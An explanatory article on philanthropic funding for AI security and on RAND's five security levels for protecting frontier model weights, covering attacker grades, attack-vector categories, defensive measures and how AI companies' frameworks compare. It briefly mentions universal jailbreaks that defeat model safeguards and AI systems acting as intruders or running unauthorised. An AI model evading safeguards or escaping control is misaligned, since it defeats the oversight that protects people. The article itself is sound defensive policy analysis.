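# Open Philanthropy's information security grants and the RAND report on securing AI model weights

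## Why did a philanthropic foundation pay to protect AI models, and what did it fund?

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model answers as its maker wants, and the final list holds everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief can fit a copy on a few hard drives and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

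The worry is that someone will steal the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Their makers often keep the weights private, though some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, which leaves nothing to steal. A thief would avoid the cost of training, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for computing alone, with research, infrastructure and data on top. Running a finished model costs far less. The thief would also escape the maker's safeguards. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can filter inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse and close customers' accounts. But the filters, monitoring and account bans run on the company's servers, so they wouldn't apply to a stolen copy, and the thief could train the refusals away.

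Potential thieves of AI models range from amateur hackers and criminals to business competitors and the intelligence services of large states. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk about why frontier AI needs protection, Dan Lahav and Sella Nevo stress the threat from states and the risk that attackers will get around safety measures. Nevo works at RAND, a large American research institute, and led its 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights", which sets out five security levels to defend against five grades of attacker. Lahav, who co-wrote the report, runs a security company.

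Open Philanthropy, which funded much of this work, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna started in 2011. According to Wikipedia's article *Coefficient Giving*, the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, began to operate independently in 2017 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a Coefficient Giving job advertisement from April 2026, reports more than $5 billion in grants since 2014, and over $140 million from the AI governance team in 2025. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks.) The organisation came to AI security through its programme on these risks, though most of its causes, such as malaria and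 farm animals, have nothing to do with computers.

### The reasoning of the funder's staff

AI companies have their own reasons to guard their weights. The best account of why a charity would also pay to protect them comes from a 2019 essay by two of the funder's staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, writing in a personal capacity. "Information security careers for GCR reduction" argued that leading AI projects would attract increasingly sophisticated attacks, including from states, and that successful theft would do harm in two ways. It would make a malicious or careless actor more likely to be the first to use a very powerful system. It would also speed up the race between developers, since a leader who expects to lose its lead to thieves has less time for safety research and testing before it deploys.

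Both harms fall mostly on people outside the company that loses the weights. A company balances the cost of security against its own losses from theft, so it can rationally spend far less on it than would be best for everyone else. This is the economic case for outside money, although the essay does not put it that way. The essay appeared three years before ChatGPT and discussed "AI-related intellectual property" in general, with no special attention to weights.

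Zabel and Muehlhauser drew on Open Philanthropy's own search for a full-time security expert to help its grantees, which began in February 2018 and had found nobody more than a year later. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures running large teams elsewhere, and the job fitted no familiar title and carried little prestige in the field. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge applicants well, and it feared that grantees would feel obliged to open their systems to anyone it hired, despite any misgivings. Zabel and Muehlhauser proposed persuading people who already cared about catastrophic risk to train in security, ideally in a top industry team or an agency such as the NSA. They guessed that about 3 to 15 such specialists were needed at the time, that demand would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and that demand for more than 75 was at least "plausible".

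The most detailed later statement is Abbey Chaver's post on an "AI infrastructure security shortlist". Chaver makes security grants at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. The post dates from the winter of 2025–26, since it invites applications to a funding round that closed on 25 January 2026. Like the 2019 essay, it disclaims any official standing, and Chaver calls the research behind it relatively shallow. The shortlist has five problems: keeping models confidential and untampered with, controlling who may use them for dangerous purposes, verifying what large computing clusters are doing, getting work safely out of untrusted AI systems, and stopping AI systems from running where nobody has authorised them. Only part of the first problem concerns stolen weights, and other parts of the list concern the risk that the AI itself is the intruder.

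Chaver expects progress to come in three steps. First, a policy research body such as RAND defines a problem and proposes a strategy. Next, a technical body, such as an AI company or a start-up like Irregular (the newer name of Lahav's firm), turns the proposal into something usable. The solution then spreads through sales, industry standards, open-source software or regulation. Chaver thinks the first step is in the best shape. Outside the AI companies, the organisations needed for the second step often do not exist, and few technical standards are ready for a legislature to adopt. Start-ups can fill some of the gap because they must sell what they build, but the protection customers will pay for today may be far weaker than what is needed against the most capable states, as the 2019 argument also implies.

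The post estimates that about 120 people have worked on significantly advancing these five areas with existential risk in mind, the equivalent of perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time. Chaver reached the figure by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each contributed. The ranges for the separate lines of work total 88 to 150 people, including 30 to 40 on protecting weights and algorithms from theft and only 1 to 5 on unauthorised AI deployments. By comparison, the post estimates that 150 to 200 people work on the security of critical infrastructure. Chaver says these numbers are uncertain because the count probably missed independent and non-public research, and AI companies have good reason to keep their security work private. Still, the numbers suggest that the field has already outgrown the 25 specialists that the 2019 essay predicted as more likely than not by 2029, even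 if the two texts count somewhat different people.

Chaver also lists arguments against the whole enterprise:

- A truly superintelligent AI would evade any protection, so all effort should go into giving it the right aims.
- The problem may be intractable for other reasons, such as cost or the ease with which people can be persuaded to help an attacker.
- Other neglected fields may be smaller still and matter as much.
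- Strong security may raise other risks, among them concentration of power and pre-emptive attack.

The post calls these objections reasonable and does not try to refute them one by one. It argues for security work on the grounds that the problems are well defined, decades of techniques already exist, and the work depends less than most safety research on how a given AI system is built. It adds that security matters most if dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. These points partly answer the first two objections. The superintelligence argument also doesn't account for human thieves, since a spy agency can steal the weights of a model that is nowhere near superintelligent. The last objection is harder to answer. If nobody can copy the strongest models, their owners keep the lead for longer, and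 a rival state that cannot steal them may consider sabotage or force. A funder that wants secure weights has to believe that a few well-guarded owners are safer than many careless ones, and neither text argues for that at length.

### Grants for security

The grants whose stated purpose is to prevent theft are small. In November 2024, according to the grant-tracking site Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy recommended $264,666 over two years for an Oxford project on securing advanced AI systems against cyber theft, led by Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin. An earlier grant went to Conjecture, a London AI company, for a four-week bootcamp to teach twenty people to secure such systems. Good Ventures lists that grant at $223,134, or about $11,000 a participant. Open Philanthropy also gave $139,228 to Effective Altruism Israel for a pilot programme to develop security talent, and has supported Heron,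 which advises people on careers in the field. These grants closely follow the 2019 diagnosis that the field was short of people.

Larger sums went to protecting model weights during outside audits. Auditors need to test frontier models, but every outsider with access to the weights is another potential source of leaks. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, received $6 million from Open Philanthropy for tools that let researchers examine advanced AI systems while preserving security and intellectual property. It later received $10,943,400 over two years, according to Good Ventures, to use its PySyft software with secure enclaves. An enclave is a sealed region of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated even during processing. An auditor's test can run on a company's model inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out. Longterm Wiki's *University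 of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* lists a further $615,000, from February 2025, for work on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A company could use the method to prove facts about its model without revealing the weights. These projects protect weights during an audit but do little to prevent theft by a burglar or a bribed engineer.

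Open Philanthropy supported three benchmarks that measure how well AI systems can hack. The benchmarks do not protect models directly, but their results matter for security because a model that hacks well can be used to steal other models and is more dangerous if stolen. Cybench uses exercises from professional hacking competitions, CVE-Bench uses known flaws in web applications, and BountyBench uses real software bugs for which companies had paid rewards. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,937,000 to Stanford University, where researchers built Cybench and BountyBench, for a benchmark of this kind.

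Since the renaming, the funder has had dedicated AI security staff. Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) says that Chaver's first project there was the map of the field behind the shortlist, and that the next was to look for people who could fill the gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, for the funding round that closed in January 2026, listed "cybersecurity for model weights" among its topics and said that first grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year. The funder also paid for part of the follow-up to RAND's work. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, credits Coefficient Giving's support for its incubation of the SL5 Task Force, which is writing a standard for the highest of RAND's five levels, but does not say how much it received.

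### The gifts to RAND

Much more money went to RAND, under much looser terms. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy made its first gift to RAND, $5.5 million to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. In its notice, Open Philanthropy praised Matheny's earlier work on technology and security at IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and in the White House. Muehlhauser, co-author of the 2019 essay and by then head of AI governance grants, recommended both this gift and the next, the largest of the discretionary AI gifts, which Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists at $10.5 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records another $2.5 million on similar terms.

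Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes an undated gift of $5 million. It was probably made in July 2024, because Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* mentions support that month and no other known gift fits. Two other gifts had narrower uses. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* names a single centre as the beneficiary, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* describes a gift for testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

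| Date | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund on emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training and research fund; RAND's graduate school; a centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
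| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to evaluate AI systems |

Open Philanthropy reports giving a further $14 million to RAND's work on biosecurity. The total of these grants is not all spending on AI security, because they also paid for fellowships, a graduate school and research on China. No public breakdown shows how much went to the study of model weights.

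The grants are therefore only loosely linked to the report. RAND published it in May 2024 and credited "gifts from RAND supporters", without naming them. Only the first three gifts in the table came early enough to have helped, and none of their notices mentions model weights. The clearest statement of a link is in the 2026 job advertisement, where Coefficient Giving says that its past grants supported RAND's Meselson Center, "which authored Securing Model Weights". This shows that the funder supported the centre, but not that it commissioned the report, chose its subject or paid for all of it.

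Tax filings make a substantial contribution likely. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of American filings, lists $50.0 million in grants to RAND between 2020 and 2024, including $39.3 million from Good Ventures. The compilation leaves out the government contracts that pay for most of RAND's research, so it shows the foundation's importance among RAND's donors but gives little indication of its share of the whole budget.

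### The dispute over influence

Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy had become a political issue before the RAND report came out. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told the paper that this network drew Washington's attention away from harms AI was already causing and towards speculative catastrophes, and that the resulting rules could favour the leading companies. The foundation had financial ties to two of those companies, through a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. In December Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI in the same year that RAND took more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

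That month, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to question how its new AI Safety Institute would choose which outside groups to fund and how good those groups' research was. Politico reported that they had RAND in mind. RAND confirmed that it had contributed to the executive order and said that it exists to give policymakers research and advice. Open Philanthropy said that the organisations it funds act independently of it.

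The terms of the gifts partly support that reply. Open Philanthropy left the spending to RAND's president, so it could not dictate a finding, and nothing in the public record suggests that it tried. Subtler influence is harder to rule out. Open Philanthropy picked a leader whose views on technology and security it admired, and a research institute that hopes for another gift knows what its donor cares about. On the charge of favouring the leading companies, the weights report contains evidence for both sides. It recommends expensive precautions that those companies had not taken, but only a rich company could afford the upper levels, and a rule requiring them would burden smaller rivals most.

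## How does the RAND report arrive at its five security levels?

RAND released an interim version of "Securing AI Model Weights" in 2023 and the final report in May 2024. Nevo and Lahav wrote the final report with Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott. Matheny, RAND's president, co-wrote the interim version. The final report's acknowledgments list him and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among the people who helped with editing, review and strategy.

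RAND (2024) covers only the risk that someone steals, copies or imitates the weights of a frontier model. It excludes tampering with a model, misuse through an ordinary customer account, theft of source code or training data, and models whose weights anyone can download. Its recommendations are only for AI companies, although RAND acknowledges that governments could also help.

Nevo's team chose to focus on weights partly because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. The architecture, the design that fixes how a model's parts connect, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many researchers need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the company doesn't have sole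 control of it. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and most staff can do their work without reading them directly.

This choice left out know-how, which may be worth as much. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the report, applied the same method to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. It measured the value of these techniques in computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Techniques can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead.

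### From attackers to levels

The team interviewed 32 experts, though the report's conclusion says 31. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six held other senior posts there. Six came from government national security, six from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The interviewees employed by frontier companies, nearly half of the total, knew the systems best, but they also had an interest in what counted as reasonable because their employers would have to pay for the recommended measures.

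With the experts' help, the team sorted attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity (OC).

| Grade | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
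| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, help from a state | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, state infrastructure built over decades | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The grades describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence service can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Insiders are hard to place on the scale because they have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but start with access. RAND groups them with the syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures needed only partly overlap.

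Next the team listed 38 attack vectors, distinct routes that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code (4 vectors), compromising existing credentials (4), undermining the access control system (4), bypassing the main security system (3), AI-specific attacks (5), nontrivial access to data or networks (3), unauthorised physical access (7), supply chain attacks (3) and human intelligence (5). The team included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most experts who commented thought a new technique likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

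The evidence comes mostly from attacks on targets other than model weights. RAND could cite only two leaks of highly capable models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. Nevo played down both leaks because each company had already shared its model quite freely, he said in a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

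The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success in a single operation, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The estimates assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic protection. Success means real progress towards the weights, not necessarily a completed theft. The scores also account for attackers who could carry out an attack but would find it too costly or risky.

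These scores largely determine the security level (SL) at which a defence is introduced. Each level is meant to stop the attackers of the same number, and a defence against a given vector first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. For example, two vectors in the human intelligence category score 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 from OC1 to OC5. Amateurs, lone professionals and criminal groups each have at most a 20 per cent chance of success with them, but an ordinary state operation has a 40 to 60 per cent chance, so the defences first appear at SL4. Two other vectors in that category score 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so defences against them first appear at SL3. RAND counts eight vectors that are likely to be feasible only for OC4 or OC5, though a summary chart in the same report shows about a dozen.

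The rule produces only part of the list of measures. Some precautions, such as layered defences, don't address a specific attack vector, and the team revised the lists over repeated rounds of consultation. RAND calls the list for each level a benchmark, meaning the estimated minimum set of measures for a system at that level.

### What the levels require

The benchmarks contain 167 measures, and each level includes everything required by the levels below it. The table shows a few characteristic measures.

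| Level | Attackers it should stop | Characteristic measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multi-factor login; access logs; basic encryption of the weights | None specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; break-in tests by an outside firm | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | A few central copies; restricted interfaces; an insider threat programme | Two |
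| SL4 | Standard operations of leading states (OC4) | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; a security team of about 100 | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | Completely isolated networks or purpose-built secure hardware; armed guards; mathematical checks of key hardware | Eight |

An independent layer should hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any single layer. Two layers cut the chance to 9 per cent, four to less than 1 per cent, and eight to less than one in 10,000. This works only if the layers share no weakness, such as an administrator with authority over several of them. RAND asks for more layers at the upper levels because states may know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and can use a new one against each layer.

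Centralised storage comes before most other protections, because a company can't control or monitor copies it doesn't know about. At SL2 the company may store the weights only on servers, and must track or search for copies across its network. At SL3 it must keep them in a few centrally managed places, and nobody can make another full copy without the approval of several people, including a senior executive.

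Restricted interfaces let people use the weights without being able to copy them. Customers already work this way when they send a question and receive an answer without seeing the weights. RAND wants similar limits for staff from SL3 upwards and offers three options. Researchers can use functions that the security team has approved after checking that repeated use would not reveal the weights. They can run any code on a secure server that sends back only a limited amount of output. Or they can work freely in a sealed room with no outside connection, and leave without the data. RAND notes that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings fit none of these options, so adopting these options would change how researchers work.

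SL3 also limits output-limited access to 100 people, access to the isolated network to 50 and the ability to make copies to 20. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access even at the companies that took security most seriously, and gave a calculation to show the danger. If a company is 98 per cent confident in each of 50 employees, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a nearly two in three chance of at least one leak. The 98 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation treats each employee's decision as independent, but it shows why background checks alone are not enough when many people can read the weights.

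Confidential computing, which first appears at SL4, puts the weights in the kind of enclave that OpenMined uses for audits. With ordinary encryption, a normal computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an attacker can steal them then. The enclave keeps the decryption key inside and runs only code that the company has checked and signed. RAND found overwhelming support for this among the experts, although the technology for AI chips was not ready for everyday use in 2024. Nevo warned against treating it as a complete solution. The only AI chip that supported it at the time was not designed to resist physical attack, and no enclave protects against the people who decide which code to sign.

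Output limits slow theft because the weights are so large. Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second, but a little over three years at 10 kilobytes a second. By then the model may be obsolete, and the company has had much longer to detect the copying.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. Models often work well with their weights rounded to save space, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful portion is at most a tenth of the full size, which shortens the three years to less than four months, so it suggests stricter limits. At SL4, the hardware might cap total output at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. Stealing the whole file would then take 20 years, and stealing a tenth of it would take two.

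Some of the example figures are hard to reconcile. For the output-limited server at SL3, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the weights per year, but also mentions a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could be used to extract 600 gigabytes a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model. RAND says that more research is needed to set the SL4 threshold accurately, and the same seems true of the SL3 figures.

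### How reliable are the levels?

The scores are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes each score as a rough average of opinion, a "center of mass" and not a mathematical mean, and the published table doesn't show how much the experts' estimates varied. Experts agreed most about digital attacks and about attackers from OC1 to OC3. They disagreed most about physical, supply chain and human intelligence attacks and about what states can do, and those estimates matter most for the upper levels.

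The experts were similarly divided over the levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo rejected both extremes in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Known breaches of well-defended organisations show that standard industry practice is not enough, and states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted. The breaches are well documented, but the failures are harder for outsiders to confirm, because a state that succeeded may have kept quiet. The national security experts in the study said most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

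Two disputes concern measures that provide much of the security at SL3 and above. In one, some experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Restricted interfaces would ease this conflict, since staff could work with a model without being able to copy it.

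The experts also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and inexpensive, and others ineffective and damaging to legitimate work. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits a day, or about 12.5 gigabytes. The SL4 example allows 50 gigabytes a year for a one-terabyte model, which that traffic would use up in four days. A company could divide the traffic among many protected sites, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit, but it would then have many more sites to guard. Output limits therefore suit research and internal use much better than a mass-market service.

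RAND's scores do not account for repeated attacks, though the report warns that many attempts raise the overall chance of success. If a vector has a 2 per cent chance of success in one operation, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. RAND would still give this vector a score of 1, the same as one that never works, and under the rule a company would need no defence against it at that level. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a defender who catches one will look out for the next, and no state would aim all its operations at a single company. Even so, a company that expects persistent attackers should treat a score of 1 with caution.

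Outside security specialists have published little detailed criticism of the method. Trade coverage such as SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* mainly repeated the report's explanation. RAND itself raises one serious objection, that a fixed list of measures can draw a company's attention away from its particular weaknesses. It describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Nevo says that companies need something comparable to the listed measures, not those exact ones. This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves open who decides whether a substitute is good enough.

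No list of questions can establish that a system is secure, because a single faulty line of code can undo all its other protections. Nevo's best answer is for companies to hire skilled outsiders, known as a red team, to try to steal the weights. No red team can match the budget of a large state, so the company should give it advantages that such an attacker would probably have, such as staff passwords, knowledge of the defences, or a few cards that each let it pass one barrier. If the team then succeeds, the company can't dismiss the result by arguing that a real attacker would have lacked those advantages. Nevo would also tie the testers' pay to success and keep the security team from learning of the test in advance.

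No SL5 system yet existed to test. RAND defines a system at the lower levels as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet achieve SL5. The necessary hardware did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND estimated that developing and deploying the critical measures might take about five years, and urged companies to start soon.

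RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since brought part of that work closer to practice. It describes a design for sites that run finished models, using one-way data links and mathematically verified components, and concludes that builders could start with proven technology. Such a site would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users may accept those limits, but most commercial AI services need frequent updates and a constant internet connection.

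## Have AI companies adopted the levels, and how secure are they?

RAND's levels are now the usual way to describe how secure model weights are. Chaver considers the report a voluntary industry standard, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) calls the levels "widely accepted standards". Some of the leading companies cite RAND's scale, but their promises of higher security are conditional, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet keep out the most sophisticated state attackers.

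### What the companies promise

Companies make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, the policies that tie their safeguards to what their models can do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that every one it covered promised to protect more dangerous models from more sophisticated thieves. The policies differ on how strong that protection should be.

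Google DeepMind used RAND's scale most directly. Its 2025 framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. However, the company addressed these recommendations to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did.

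OpenAI's 2025 framework did not use RAND's levels. It listed security controls, such as strict access management and outside audits, for models with "High" capability, for example those that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for the more dangerous "Critical" category and promised to halt development of any such model until it had. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

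xAI and Microsoft described attackers instead of citing a level. In 2025 xAI said that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing, and Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against most criminal groups and insiders. These are roughly the attackers SL3 should stop. Meta's 2025 framework named no attacker. For its most dangerous category, Meta promised to restrict access to a few experts and to prevent theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practical, which leaves it a lot of room.

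Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, mentions SL4 only as a recommendation for all developers. The policy separates such recommendations from what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
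| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Research projects on extreme security; central records of AI development | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic also makes two promises that depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a model in the last row, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if several companies are closely matched and one of them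 is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears.

Anthropic's earlier promises were stronger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safety and security measures. It also mentioned a future standard, ASL-4, for protecting against theft by states. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic never clearly defined that standard, and a footnote already let the company lower its protections if competitors did not have equivalent ones. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping the implied promise to pause and moving SL4 into the recommendations. Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder whom RAND thanked for help with its report, led the rewrite.

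Anthropic's main justification is that if a careful company slows down alone, the least careful ones set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its post on the rewrite, also appeals to RAND. A summary of the post cites RAND's judgment that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. But RAND's judgment was about SL5, and the protection Anthropic stopped promising corresponds to SL4.

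Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to accept it, largely because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Their main worry about other companies is that they will copy the weaker commitments but not the new public reports that came with them.

Chaver's description is therefore more accurate about the terms AI companies use than about what they have committed to do. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use RAND's levels mainly to say what everyone should do, and neither has committed to meeting SL4 regardless of what its rivals do.

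### Anthropic's ASL-3 compared with SL3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is the company's own standard, separate from RAND's similarly named SL3, and covers misuse by customers as well as theft. Anthropic said in its report on the activation that the standard's security measures protect weights against thieves who do not work for a state. These include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for sensitive actions, and control over the software on staff computers.

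Many of the measures resemble RAND's. Anthropic's page of changes to the policy lists the security controls it planned in October 2024, though it called the plan non-binding (Anthropic 2026). Researchers would get tools that did not give them direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would get it only temporarily, and would need a hardware key, a stated reason and another employee's approval. The plan also included fake model weights to lure intruders and a programme against insider threats. Restricted interfaces and insider-threat programmes are both characteristic of SL3.

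The biggest difference concerns insiders. RAND expects SL3 to stop an insider as well as a criminal group. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating it. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

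The changelog in Anthropic's current policy explains why the company relaxed the requirement. The danger that ASL-3 addresses arises when many people can use a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. The first point is plausible, because a jailbreak doesn't require stealing the weights. The second is weaker, because a single insider could publish the weights for everyone. Even if the reasoning was sincere, the timing looks bad, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

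Anthropic still had not closed this gap in August 2026, when it published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers of its models. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the report, the appendix on weights treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with state hackers who combine several software flaws that nobody else has discovered. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, is secure against these attackers.

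The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys, hourly identity checks for privileged cloud accounts, and central monitoring. It does not list confidential computing, which RAND introduces at SL4. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without revealing which six, so outsiders cannot tell how completely the listed controls work.

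### How secure are the companies in practice?

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers far too low against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

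Anthropic disputed the account of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can't count the people who can read the weights or test whether two layers of defence share a weakness. The rating could be too low if a company keeps good defences secret, or too high if its published controls work badly. The phrase "just below SL3" is also vague. Each level requires every measure on its list, so a company could be below SL3 because it lacks one measure or a dozen.

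Open Philanthropy supported both the RAND centre and Rosen's Oxford project, so the critics are not entirely independent of the funder either. But Anthropic's own report supports the main conclusion, that its weights are not safe from a determined state, and a company has little reason to exaggerate that weakness. There is less evidence of exactly where either company stands relative to SL3, and for OpenAI it depends more heavily on Rosen and the newspaper's unnamed sources.

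Known thefts are little help in judging the companies' defences. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The December 2026 assessments describe a vulnerability, not a theft. The absence of confirmed thefts is mildly reassuring about criminals, who often reveal themselves by demanding money or selling what they took, but much less so about intelligence services, which would keep a theft secret.

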